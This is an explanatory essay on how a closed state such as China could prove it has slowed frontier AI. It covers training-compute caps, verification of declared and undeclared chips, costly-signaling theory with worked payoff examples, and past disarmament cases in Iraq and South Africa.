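# Costly signals a closed state could send to prove it has slowed frontier AI

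## What would a closed state have to prove, and why is its word not enough?

Frontier AI is the most capable general-purpose AI of its time and the work that produces it. Researchers have drafted several international agreements that would slow or halt this work, mostly out of concern that it could end in catastrophe. Baker, Kulp and colleagues point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) that a government that holds back alone may fall behind. Such a government will therefore want to know what its rivals are really doing. Verification is the set of checks one state uses to judge whether another is doing what it says.

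Those checks matter most when the announcement comes from a closed state, where no free press, opposition or independent court can expose a false official claim. The announcement alone is cheap talk, because the state could make it just as easily if it were false. To be believed, the state would have to add a costly signal, an action that a state with something to hide would find too expensive or risky to take. For instance, it might let foreign inspectors into its data centers or destroy some of its chips. How much such an action proves depends on exactly what the state says it has slowed.

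### How developers make frontier AI

The main physical input to frontier AI is the AI chip, a processor built to do many simple calculations in parallel. *What you need to know about AI chips*, from the nonprofit Epoch AI, estimates that the five largest chip designers had shipped roughly 20 million by late 2025. One company, TSMC, makes nearly all leading-edge AI chips, mostly in Taiwan. China's Huawei relies on a separate manufacturing chain because US export controls restricted its access to TSMC. Because chips differ in computing power, analysts count them in H100-equivalents, based on the Nvidia H100, a 2022 chip priced at about $34,000.

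Developers link thousands of these chips in data centers, which need a great deal of electricity and cooling. The largest known data center, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*.

During a training run, chips adjust a model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine how it behaves. The first stage, pre-training, uses very large general datasets, and post-training then adapts the model further. The size of a run is the total number of arithmetic operations it performs, or FLOP. The same chips can then run the finished model for users, which engineers call inference. Research also uses a lot of computing power (compute) for small-scale experiments, artificial training data, and models that are never released to the public.

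The final training run takes up a fairly small part of an AI developer's compute budget. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated its share of research and development compute costs at 9.6% for OpenAI in 2024, 12.3% for the Chinese company Z.ai and 22.6% for MiniMax, which is also Chinese. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that inference took about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025.

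### What "slowed" could mean

A state that says it has slowed frontier AI could mean that it has capped the size of training runs. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty with such a cap for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The draft prohibits training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Before a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer must report it, with all code and data, and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Runs below 10^22 FLOP need no permission. A lower limit of 10^23 FLOP applies to post-training of models that predate the agreement, because many of those models are already free to download and nobody can recall them.

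The ban's limit is well below current practice. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reports that its V4-Pro model has 49 billion parameters active at a time and was trained on more than 32 trillion tokens (word fragments). A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as six times the product of these two figures, which gives about 9 × 10^24 FLOP for pre-training alone.

| Model | Developer | Estimated training FLOP | Multiple of the 10^24 limit | Basis |
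|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek (China) | 3 × 10^24 | 3 | Scher and colleagues |
| gpt-oss-120B | OpenAI (US) | 5 × 10^24 | 5 | Scher and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek (China) | 9 × 10^24 | 9 | Rule of thumb, from DeepSeek figures |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI (US) | 2.1 × 10^25 | 21 | Epoch AI |
| Doubao-pro | ByteDance (China) | 2.5 × 10^25 | 25 | Epoch AI |
| Grok 4 | xAI (US) | 5 × 10^26 | 500 | Epoch AI |

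Proposed treaty thresholds range from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP, according to Scholefield, Martin and Barten's *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025). The European Union's AI Act attaches extra duties to models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP but does not ban them. All of these thresholds use training compute as a proxy for danger. Capability tends to rise with compute, and compute is easier to measure, but the correlation is loose and changes over time.

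That shift is the main weakness of a cap, because a state could comply fully and still make progress. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of capability by two-thirds each year. If the trend held for three years, a legal training run of 10^24 FLOP would achieve what takes 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP at the start, which is more than GPT-4 took.

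For this reason the same draft would also halt certain research, a second thing "slowed" could mean. Developers of medium-sized models could use only techniques from an approved list, and researchers could not work on better general-purpose methods. Research leaves fewer physical traces than a data center does, but Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute, few enough for interviews and intelligence work to cover. Work on how to check such a halt is still at an early stage, and *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) warns that publishing verification methods could also help evaders.

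Reducing the number of chips in use would be a blunter measure. It would limit both training and research without anyone having to define a forbidden technique, but it would also reduce the supply of ordinary AI services. The state could also reverse the reduction if it had only switched the chips off.

The weakest meaning of "slowed" is a delayed release. The model exists, and the state's own engineers and armed forces can use it while the public waits. A delay would also be hard to see from abroad. By Epoch AI's measure, Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, but the gap has ranged from four to 14 months, so an extra six months could look like ordinary variation.

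### Three claims in one announcement

Whichever meaning of "slowed" the state chooses, it has to convince its rival that it uses its declared compute (the chips and sites it has reported to others) as stated, that it has no undeclared compute, and that the restraint will last. The first two claims follow Baker and colleagues, who divide verification into checking the declared uses of large-scale compute and ruling out undeclared ones.

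A state would break the first claim if it ran a forbidden training job at a site it had reported, perhaps labeled as inference. Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, for example, could pass 10^24 FLOP in about ten hours if the whole site were used for training. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that the site has about 81,000 H100-equivalents. One H100 can perform up to 9.9 × 10^14 operations a second at the precision Scher and colleagues use for their unit, and the ten-hour figure assumes that training reaches 35% of that theoretical speed, the top of the range Denain and Wu assume for pre-training. A list of sites is therefore weak evidence that a state is keeping to a cap unless somebody also checks what the chips are doing.

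The second claim concerns undeclared chips. Scher and colleagues would require every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents to sit in a declared facility. The limit reflects how long so few chips would take to do a large training run. Sixteen H100s at full theoretical speed perform about 10^22 operations in a week, the level at which monitoring begins. They would need almost two years to reach 10^24, and more than five at 35% of that speed. Undeclared clusters of this size or smaller are therefore tolerable as long as nobody links them together.

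Larger gaps in the record are harder to tolerate. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the company that owns them, and could attribute another 1.12 million only to China as a whole. Epoch AI also estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through the end of 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of the country's total. Even a truthful government might struggle to list those chips, since their owners have had good reason to hide them. Checking only well-known laboratories would not be enough either, because Epoch AI finds that most AI compute worldwide is probably outside the top frontier developers.

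Koopmanschap and Barten split the second claim into tracking newly made chips and finding old ones. They expect the search for old chips to fail first as violations require less compute, because a small facility looks much like any other building. Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China each to assume that the other is hiding chips.

The third claim is about the future, so inspecting today's machines cannot establish it. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) describes two reasons why a sincere promise might not hold. The paper is about American promises to rivals, but both reasons also apply to a closed state's promises. The first is the power shift problem: a penalty that deters a state now may look trivial once powerful AI has made that state much stronger. The second is the type shift problem: leaders leave office or change their minds, so a signal about their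 present intentions goes out of date.

A rival can judge breakout time, which is how long the state would need to return to full-speed development after abandoning its restraint. Scher and colleagues concede that a country with its chips intact might move quickly, whereas one that had dismantled its chips and the industry behind them might need a decade or more. Few governments will want to accept such a long delay. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) argues that states probably prefer agreements with a plausible way out, in case their view of AI's risks and benefits changes. However, an easier exit makes the third claim less valuable to the other side.

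### What a free press adds

In an open state, the absence of a scandal is evidence that an official claim is true. To illustrate with invented probabilities, suppose a false claim would have an 80% chance of being exposed within a year, and a true claim would never be wrongly reported as false. A year without exposure then multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 1/(1 − 0.8), or five. A rival who initially thought the claim had a 50% chance of being true would now put it at about 83%. If the chance of exposure in a closed state is only 5%, the same year multiplies the odds by only 1.05, and the rival ends at 51%. Outsiders therefore learn almost nothing from the absence of a scandal in a closed state, because they would probably see none even if the claim were false.

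Several institutions make a secret AI project more likely to be exposed. A reporter can publish an engineer's account without asking the government. Baker and colleagues draw on 2024 press reports for their examples of AI companies that fell short of safety commitments or suppressed whistleblowers. Independent courts can compel a company or a ministry to produce documents, and can punish people who lie under oath. Opposition politicians have a motive to look for deception because they gain from embarrassing the government. Publicly traded companies must publish accounts and face some legal risk if the figures are false. A project large enough to matter in frontier AI would have to get past all of these checks for as long as the deception lasted.

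It is less clear that these institutions would punish a broken promise once someone exposed it. Political scientists use the term "audience costs" for the damage to a leader's reputation from breaking a public commitment. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would penalize a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, particularly if the country seemed to benefit. An open state's advantage is therefore more in detection than in punishment.

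Detection also has gaps in open states, which run classified programs and whose companies keep commercial secrets. OpenAI is the only frontier developer that has directly disclosed its computing capacity over several years, measured in electrical power. Epoch AI's estimate of Google DeepMind's capacity at the end of 2025 ranges from about 1.0 million to 2.5 million H100-equivalents. A foreign government could not verify a training cap from public American sources, though it would have a much better chance of hearing about a large breach.

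A closed state could probably carry out a slowdown faster than the United States, because its leaders can order every company to stop without first winning a vote or a lawsuit. Scher and colleagues suggest that the United States might have to gather its chips through eminent domain, the power to take private property for public purposes, and compensate the owners. The United States also needed an act of Congress, in 1998, to bind American companies to the Chemical Weapons Convention. But a closed state's leaders could use the same power to revoke the order just as fast, and in secret, which makes the third claim harder to believe.

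### How far China fits

China's political system fits the definition of a closed state. The Communist Party controls the domestic news media and the courts, and allows no opposition party to compete for power. China's AI industry is more open, because its companies publish a good deal that outsiders can use.

DeepSeek is the clearest case. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that the company released V4-Pro for anyone to download, and that it was then the largest model available that way. Foreign engineers can test the model directly. The technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), even gives the mathematical function that decides which parts of the network handle a given piece of text. Stock exchange rules have also led companies to disclose financial information. Denain and Wu took figures for research and development compute spending from the filings MiniMax and Z.ai made when they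 listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Over roughly a year, MiniMax spent $141 million and Z.ai spent $216 million, excluding hardware Z.ai owns.

All of this depends on what companies choose, or are allowed, to publish. If Chinese laboratories stopped releasing models, a foreign analyst could not tell from that alone whether they had slowed development or continued without publishing. Some of their published claims are also in doubt. In the newsletter analysis *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, techbuzzchina asks whether it is technically plausible that the delivery company Meituan trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips, as it says it did.

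Satellite monitoring depends less on Chinese cooperation. Epoch AI followed the Horinger site from land clearing in October 2023 to August 2026. The blur of moving cooling fans and the cars parked outside were part of its evidence that buildings were in operation. Its forecast of when the next building would open relied on a local government notice, which the authorities could have withheld. Analysts can estimate the site's size and power use from the images, but they cannot tell whether its computers are training a model or answering chatbot users.

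## What makes a signal costly enough to believe?

The idea of a costly signal comes from economics. Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) begins with an employer who cannot tell how productive an applicant will be. Asking doesn't help, because every applicant will claim to be productive. In Spence's example, a less productive worker is worth 1 to the employer and a more productive worker is worth 2. A unit of education costs a less productive worker 1 and a more productive worker, who may, for instance, find studying easier, 0.5.

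Suppose employers pay a wage of 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. Less productive workers would have to spend 1.5 to earn the extra 1, so they don't study. More productive workers would have to spend only 0.75, so they do. Employers can then rely on the diploma even if the courses taught nothing useful. The diploma is informative because it costs the two groups different amounts. If it cost everyone 0.75, everyone would get one and employers would learn nothing from it.

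Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, applied similar reasoning to states that want others to trust them. A state that makes the first concession risks being exploited, but Kydd found that states can still reassure each other if trustworthy ones are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. A government that wanted both sides to slow frontier AI might therefore stop first and accept some risk of falling behind, while one that only wanted a lead would not consider the pause worth that risk.

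### A worked example

Suppose the announcing state wants its rival to slow down too, and the rival will do so only if it believes the signal. An honest state gains 10 if the rival slows. A cheating state, which would secretly carry on while the rival held back, gains 25. Either gets nothing if the rival doesn't slow. The numbers are invented, but it is reasonable to assume that the cheating state has more to gain. In the table, a flat cost is one that honest and cheating states both bear, regardless of what they do later.

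| Signal | Honest state's net gain | Cheating state's net gain | Who would send it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement alone, cost 0 | 10 | 25 | Both |
| Flat cost of 4 | 6 | 21 | Both |
| Flat cost of 15 | −5 | 10 | Only the cheat |
| Flat cost of 26 | −16 | −1 | Neither |
| Cost of 4, plus a 70% chance that a cheat loses 40 | 6 | −7 | Only the honest state |

Any flat cost that deters a cheating state also deters an honest one. At a flat cost of 15, only a cheating state would send the signal, so a rival that took it as proof of honesty would always be wrong.

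An agreement to admit inspectors could be the signal that separates the two states. Each state loses 4 by hosting the visits, and a cheat also has a 70% chance of being exposed and losing another 40, perhaps through sanctions. Its expected loss from exposure is 28, which is more than it hoped to gain. At this penalty, the inspectors need a better than 52.5% chance of finding a secret program for the signal to work. If they wrongly accused an honest state more than 15% of the time, and it suffered the same loss of 40, the honest state would do better to keep them out.

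The example assumes that the cheating state keeps its gain of 25 even after exposure. If exposure came early enough for the rival to resume its own work and erase that gain, a detection rate of about 32% would be enough. Finding a secret program early is therefore much more valuable than finding it after it has succeeded.

Real signals separate honest states from cheats less cleanly. If 90% of honest states and 30% of cheats would accept inspections, a rival who began 50% confident that a state was honest would become 75% confident after an acceptance and 12.5% confident after a refusal. If half of honest states would instead refuse because they feared for their military secrets, an acceptance would raise the rival's confidence only to 62.5%, and a refusal would lower it only to about 42%.

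In *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, Yoder (2026) identifies this reluctance as one reason why reassuring an adversary is harder than threatening one. A signal only has to be costly to a dishonest state. A state that is ready to fight can often find threats that only a weak state would be afraid to make. But the best-known reassuring gestures leave even a sincere state more vulnerable. When sincere states avoid these gestures, a cheat that also avoids them does not stand out.

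Yoder adds that a rival may misread why a state is cooperating. Because of American export controls, a Chinese slowdown could reflect a shortage of chips as easily as a decision to hold back. A state that slowed for lack of chips would probably speed up once it had them. More generally, cooperation under pressure is weak evidence of what a state will do after the pressure lifts.

### Four kinds of cost

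Political scientists long worked with two kinds of costly signal, which Fearon (1997) called sinking costs and tying hands in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*. A leader sinks costs by doing something immediately expensive, such as mobilizing troops, and ties hands by creating a cost that will follow only if the leader breaks a commitment. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, noticed that these kinds differ both in when the state bears the cost and in whether the cost depends on its later conduct. Combining the two distinctions gives four kinds of cost.

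| Kind of cost | When the state pays | Does later conduct change the cost? | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | Now | No | Spending money on a new center for testing AI models |
| Installment | Later | No | Funding chip accounting at data centers for ten years |
| Reducible | Now | Yes | Placing chips abroad, where the host can seize them after a breach |
| Tying hands | Later | Yes | Signing a treaty that imposes sanctions after a breach |

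Sunk and installment costs are the flat costs in the worked example. Paying them shows that a state has money and wants something, but a cheating state may want it more than an honest one. An installment cost also depends on the state continuing to pay, and Quek notes that a promise to pay later may need to be backed by a penalty. For a slowdown, though, recurring payments have an advantage over a single payment, because if a closed state stops funding the checks or sends the inspectors home, its rival learns at once that something has changed.

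Quek developed the idea of reducible costs for threats, so it needs some adaptation. A government that builds bomb shelters pays for them immediately and recovers part of the cost if it goes to war, because fewer of its people die. This makes its threat to fight more believable. Patell and Guest reverse the incentive so that a state recovers the cost by showing restraint. In one of their proposals, a country houses many of its AI chips in a jurisdiction it does not control and can use them remotely for as long as it honors its promise.

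Most real actions combine several kinds of cost. Quek gives the example of an American nuclear base on an ally's soil. Construction is a sunk cost, and upkeep, which Quek puts at about $260 million a year for one NATO base, is an installment cost. Destroying 10,000 H100s, at about $34,000 each, would be a sunk cost of $340 million and would also remove computing power that a cheating state would have used. Inspections combine a modest recurring expense with a penalty that falls only on a state that has violations to find.

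CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, applied the four kinds of costly signal to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023). The paper treats accounting tools for the chips in data centers as an installment cost, and public commitments to test AI models as a way to tie hands. It also lists large investments in testing facilities as a sunk cost, and work on AI models whose reasoning people can interpret as a reducible cost. These last two would reveal little about a slowdown, because a state racing ahead in secret would also have good reasons to want them.

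### When the prize is decisive

The figures in the worked example were all of similar size. Patell and Guest examine a case where the prize is so large that ordinary costs no longer matter. In their model, the United States is about to acquire AI that would let it dominate its adversaries, and wants to convince them that it will not. An adversary that remains unconvinced starts a preventive war, which costs each side *c*. An aggressive American government would gain *V* from domination, while a restrained one would gain nothing.

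A restrained government would accept a sunk cost of up to *c* to avoid the war. An aggressive government would pay up to *c* + *V*, because avoiding the war now would also let it dominate later. If *c* is 20 and *V* is 100, the limits are 20 and 120. Any sunk cost large enough to deter the aggressive government would also deter the restrained one, so observers cannot use sunk costs to tell them apart. Installment costs fail for the same reason.

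This proof assumes that the signal costs both governments the same amount. Spence's diploma works as a signal because studying is harder for some workers than for others. An announcing state could look for actions that are similarly harder on a cheat than on an honest state. An honest state that gave up a large share of its chips would lose some ordinary AI services. A cheat would also lose the computing power for its secret project, unless it had enough chips hidden elsewhere.

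Tying hands instead imposes a penalty *m* only on a government that breaks its promise. If *m* is at least as large as *V*, even an aggressive government gains nothing by breaking it. Both types would then make the promise, so the adversary would not learn which type it faced, but it would no longer need to know. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, describes this as the difference between signaling, which reveals what a state already wants, and commitment, which changes what it is in the state's interest to do.

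The hard part is making the penalty large enough, which is the power shift problem. If the gain from cheating in the worked example rises from 25 to 100, a loss of 40 does not deter cheating even when exposure is certain. With a 70% chance of exposure, the penalty would have to exceed 137. A power shift would also put chips held abroad at risk. Patell and Guest warn that a government with decisive military power might take them back by force, although the host could try to destroy them first.

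The type shift problem remains even when a signal correctly reveals what a government wants. In Patell and Guest's formal version, a restrained government turns aggressive with probability *p* before the critical moment, and its rival holds back only if *p* is no greater than the cost of preventive war divided by the cost of domination. The same condition can describe a slowdown, with the cost of continuing the AI race in place of the cost of war. If being overtaken would hurt the rival ten times as much as continuing to race, the rival should slow down only if it puts the chance of a later betrayal at 10% or less, and few governments could be that sure of another country's next leader.

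A state could make its commitment more believable by removing its own ability to break it. Patell and Guest use the term "foreclosure guarantee" for an action that makes a later one very difficult or impossible. Their main example is AI that would refuse to help its own government dominate other countries. Developers cannot yet make models refuse requests reliably, and foreign governments would struggle to confirm that a model would refuse. Even a model that refused might help build a successor without that restriction.

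A simpler physical equivalent of a slowdown is to dismantle the chips and the factories that could replace them. The rival would still need to know that there were no others. Factories can also be rebuilt, so dismantling them lengthens breakout time but doesn't rule out breakout permanently.

Governments are reluctant to go this far. Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, argues that states have avoided tying their hands during and since the Cold War because a binding commitment could drag them into a war they did not want. A state considering an AI slowdown would similarly worry that it could not respond if its rival broke out of the slowdown first. Brundage, in *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, accepts that decisively proving good intentions may require giving up more flexibility than some governments will tolerate.

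### How a slowdown differs from a promise not to dominate

A state that announces a slowdown has an easier task than the United States has in this model. The United States is making a promise about what it will do with decisive AI once it has it, while the announcing state is promising not to build such AI yet. If outsiders discover a secret program before it succeeds, they can impose the penalty while the cheating state is still weak enough to be hurt by it. Exposure may also deprive the state of its prize, and in that case a 32% detection rate was enough.

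The rival's choice is also less drastic, because a decision to slow its own AI work is easier to reverse than a war is to end. The rival does not need complete certainty. Patell and Guest point out that an adversary may doubt whether AI can bring a decisive advantage, in which case a moderate increase in its confidence that the other state has slowed could be enough.

A closed state has fewer ways to bind itself than an open one. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could strengthen congressional control over the use of force and tighten the reporting rules for secret weapons programs. Both measures depend on a legislature that can defy the executive. The paper leaves open how other countries might adapt its ideas.

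An automatic penalty is easier to transfer to a closed state, because foreigners can administer it. Patell and Guest cite the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, under which United Nations sanctions would return after a complaint unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended. If a closed state such as China accepted a similar rule for AI, its rival would not have to trust that state's courts or legislators. The penalty would still depend on someone detecting the breach.

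### Can autocrats tie their hands at home?

Leaders can face audience costs without elections. Jessica Weeks argued in *Autocratic Audience Costs* (2008) that senior party members or generals can also remove a leader who backs down. For that risk to make a signal believable, they must be able to coordinate against the leader, and foreign governments must see that they can. Weeks studied military disputes after the Second World War and found that threats from most kinds of autocracy were about as effective as threats from democracies. Personalist dictatorships were an exception, since one leader controls the appointments and security services that any challenger would need.

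China has moved closer to that exception. Xi Jinping has led the Communist Party since 2012, and in 2018 the national legislature abolished the two-term limit on the presidency. A foreign government could reasonably doubt that other senior officials would remove Xi for breaking a promise about AI.

The wider Chinese public can also make a signal costly. In *Authoritarian Signaling, Mass Audiences, and Nationalist Protest in China* (2013), Jessica Chen Weiss compared two crises with the United States. In 1999, after American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, the government allowed large street protests. In 2001, after an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter jet, it prevented them. Weiss argues that allowing protests shows resolve, because protests are costly to suppress once they have begun and could turn against the government. She argues that preventing them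 shows a willingness to cooperate, because the government risks looking weak to nationalists.

These findings are hard to apply to an AI slowdown. Audience costs require people who know that the leader has broken a promise and want to punish the leader for it. The officials who knew about a secret AI program would mostly be those who had approved it or worked on it. If the public found out, nationalists might well admire a program that had put China ahead.

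A government could still openly accept public anger at home at the start, for example by closing popular AI services or letting investors in AI companies take large losses. That would resemble the decision to prevent protests in 2001. But a government that secretly continued its frontier AI work could accept the same anger, so this would be another flat cost. The penalty for cheating would therefore have to come mainly from abroad.

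### Do people believe costly signals?

The theory assumes that the receiver draws the right conclusion from a signal. *Are Costly Signals More Credible?* (Quek, 2016) tested this with games in which one player could pay to back up a threat and another decided whether to give way. Players assigned a strong motive to fight were more likely to pay, so the payment was informative, but receivers were equally likely to give way with or without it. Even a threat that cost nothing deterred 51% of receivers in the online version and 56% in a laboratory at MIT.

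The payment in those games was small, which may explain why receivers ignored it. Quek's later experiments varied the amount. In December 2017, 1,707 American adults read about Country X, which threatened war unless Country Z withdrew from a disputed territory. Each participant read about one kind of cost, set at 0, 2 or 10 on a scale where 10 meant "extremely costly". They then rated from 0 to 6 how likely X was to carry out its threat.

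| Kind of cost | Average rating at cost 0 | At cost 2 | At cost 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Installment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |
| Tying hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |

For three of the four kinds, a small cost was no more convincing than no cost at all. Quek links this to Fearon's conjecture that a half-hearted signal may suggest a lack of resolve. If the pattern also holds for restraint, a state might gain nothing by scrapping a few hundred old chips. Only reducible costs earned higher ratings at each step. The increase for installment costs from 0 to 10 was small enough to be chance, perhaps because participants discounted future payments.

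Comparisons between the four kinds of cost are less reliable. A cost of zero is the same whatever its kind, yet the ratings at zero ranged from 3.11 to 4.45. That 1.34-point gap probably comes largely from the wording, and it is larger than the full effect of any kind of cost except the reducible kind. The participants were also ordinary Americans judging a threat between imaginary countries, a very different situation from intelligence analysts judging a promise by China. However, Quek cites Yarhi-Milo, Renshon and Kertzer (2018), who found that a sample of political elites responded to costly signals much as the general public did.

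Fewer experiments have examined reassurance. Yoder and Haynes (2020) tested Kydd's model in the laboratory and reported strong support for it. Patell and Guest cite a survey experiment by Takei (2025), who concluded that audience costs can make assurances credible. Together with the results on threats, these findings give some reason to expect that a large enough signal would have an effect. They provide little evidence of how large it would have to be between two governments that already expect each other to cheat.

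### Expensive signals and signals that are hard to fake

Some signals are believable even though they cost an honest sender very little. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (Rosenstock, 2023) gives the example of gazelles that jump high when they see a predator. The jump is good evidence that a gazelle would be hard to catch, because a slow or weak one cannot jump that high. The bright colors of poisonous frogs are easier to copy, and some harmless frogs copy them.

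Rosenstock argues that a signal's cost and the difficulty of faking it can't be sharply separated, since both discourage dishonest senders. In a mathematical model by Rosenstock and Cailin O'Connor, players who had betrayed a partner could apologize and promise to cooperate. Cooperation could survive false apologies if apologizing was costly or if insincere apologies were hard to make, and either property could substitute for the other. The result depended on the same players meeting repeatedly and on some of them being willing to take the first risk.

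The difference between how expensive a signal is and how hard it is to fake matters to a state that wants to prove a slowdown, because an honest state bears only the expense. If a government crushed $340 million worth of chips on television, viewers could not tell whether the chips had worked before they were crushed, or how many more the government had. A visit to a data center that foreign inspectors had chosen that morning might cost a tiny fraction of that sum, but it would be better evidence, at least about that building, because a cheating state would have only hours to hide a training run.

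A signal can also become easier to fake once people rely on it. Rosenstock relates this to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to lose its value when it becomes a target. If a rival rewards low computing use at declared sites, or inspectors always count the same racks of chips, the announcing state has a reason to train its models elsewhere.

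## What happened when closed states tried to prove restraint before?

No government has yet tried to prove that it slowed its AI work, but several have tried to prove that they gave up nuclear or chemical weapons. Soviet arms control is the best-known precedent, but the two superpowers inspected each other under treaties, while the governments in the table acted alone or under pressure from stronger countries. All of these governments except apartheid South Africa's ran fully closed states. South Africa had a parliamentary opposition and some independent newspapers, although it denied the Black majority a vote and kept its bombs secret from almost everyone.

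These cases repeatedly involve the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which inspects chemical sites.

| Case | Who watched | Could the state undo it? | Did rivals believe it? | What happened later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1991: destroyed banned weapons in secret | No outsiders | With difficulty | No | US-led invasion, 2003 |
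| South Africa, 1990–91: took apart its nuclear bombs | No outsiders at first, then the IAEA | Yes, since it kept the uranium | Yes, after long checks | Negotiated move to majority rule, 1994 |
| Libya, 2004: shipped out nuclear equipment | American, British and IAEA staff | Only by buying it again | Yes | Rebels with NATO air support overthrew Gaddafi, 2011 |
| North Korea, 2008: blew up a cooling tower | Television crews, an American diplomat | Yes | Only briefly | Same regime, larger arsenal |
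| North Korea, 2018: blew up test tunnels | Journalists | Yes | Mostly not | Same regime, larger arsenal |
| Syria, 2013–14: gave up declared chemical weapons | OPCW and UN | Not for the declared stock | Only for the declared stock | Rebels overthrew Assad, 2024 |
| Iran, 2016: cut back uranium enrichment | IAEA, continuously | Mostly yes | Largely, until the US left the deal in 2018 | Israeli and American attacks, 2025 and 2026 |

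### Iraq destroyed its weapons in secret

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to surrender its chemical and biological weapons, its nuclear weapons program and its longer-range missiles. It kept sanctions in place to make Iraq comply. The UN set up a special commission, UNSCOM, to oversee most of the work. The Council's resolution required destruction "under international supervision" (UNSCOM, 1999).

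Iraq declared 48 operational missiles, withheld 85 others, and declared none of its biological weapons, according to an UNSCOM account republished by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2008). In March 1992 Iraq told UNSCOM that it had secretly destroyed the withheld weapons the previous summer. It admitted in 1997 that it had kept no written or visual records of the destruction, because it had not expected to have to prove it.

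Inspectors therefore had to reconstruct what had happened from wreckage and interviews. Iraq produced a document to support its claim to have destroyed 15 missile warheads at Nibai on 9 July 1991, but aerial photographs from that day showed no warheads or destruction there. Iraq also said it had destroyed missile launchers at another site in July 1991, and changed the date to October only after photographs contradicted its account. For six years it had coached its staff to support the false version. UNMOVIC (2005), the commission that replaced UNSCOM, concluded that the secret destruction of VX, a nerve agent, had removed physical evidence and left serious doubt about how much Iraq had made.

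The UN inspectors were far more confident about weapons they had destroyed themselves or watched Iraq destroy. The Project on Defense Alternatives, an American research group, lists 57 such missiles and 50 such missile warheads. This comparison within Iraq is better evidence for the value of witnesses than any comparison between countries, because the government, the inspectors and the types of weapon were the same.

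Tapes of Saddam Hussein's meetings, which American forces captured in 2003, help explain why Iraq hid its disarmament. Pauly (2025), in *The Art of Coercion*, argues that threats often fail because the target expects punishment whatever it does. The book's chapter on Iraq, *Sanctions with Inspectors*, describes how Hussein Kamil, Saddam's son-in-law, persuaded the leadership in 1991 to declare only what inspectors already knew. Officials feared that a fuller confession would give the United States an excuse to attack. At one centrifuge laboratory, engineers stripped the building, removed the topsoil and built an exact replica without traces of enriched uranium.

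After Kamil defected in August 1995, Iraq could no longer tell what its rivals knew, so it released boxes of secret documents and blamed him for hiding them. The CIA concluded in 2004 that this had been a real attempt to come clean and that Iraq's major concealment efforts had ended in 1995. But at the time, the confession made outsiders more suspicious, because it revealed weapons work that the UN had not suspected and so proved that Iraq could hide a large program. A closed state that corrected an old lie about its chips could expect a similar reaction.

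Historians disagree about who was mainly at fault. *Cheater's Dilemma* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2020) emphasizes that Saddam's government struggled to control its own officials and feared that neither confession nor denial would end sanctions. Pauly puts more of the blame on the United States. In 1997 Secretary of State Madeleine Albright rejected the view that sanctions should end if Iraq met its weapons obligations. Saddam told advisers in 1998 that Iraq had nothing left, "not even one screw". Iraq stopped cooperating with inspectors that year. When it readmitted them in November 2002, it had no weapons program left to surrender. The United States invaded in March 2003 and found no stockpiles.

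### South Africa kept its operating records

South Africa also disarmed without witnesses. In 1990 and 1991 it took apart six finished nuclear bombs and an unfinished seventh, and shredded most of the weapon designs. It joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty on 10 July 1991, and the first IAEA inspection team arrived that November. President F. W. de Klerk did not tell the public about the bombs until 24 March 1993. The Institute for Science and International Security reports that officials had feared confrontational inspections like those in Iraq, and that the inspectors suspected a weapons program soon after they arrived.

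However, South Africa had kept its highly enriched uranium and the operating records of the plants that made it, so inspectors could check its past production. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope used in bombs. An enrichment plant concentrates uranium-235 but cannot create it, so all that enters must end up in the product, the waste or the equipment. If there is less product in storage than the records imply, some may be missing.

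*Nuclear Verification in South Africa* (von Baeckmann, Dillon and Perricos, 1995) describes months of work comparing operating and accounting records with the material itself. Inspectors needed access to closed plants and extensive help from the government. After de Klerk's announcement, the IAEA added nuclear weapons experts to the team. According to *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* (2023), South Africa invited the agency to every site connected with the old program and filled its unused test shafts with concrete under IAEA supervision. The agency found no sign that the program had survived.

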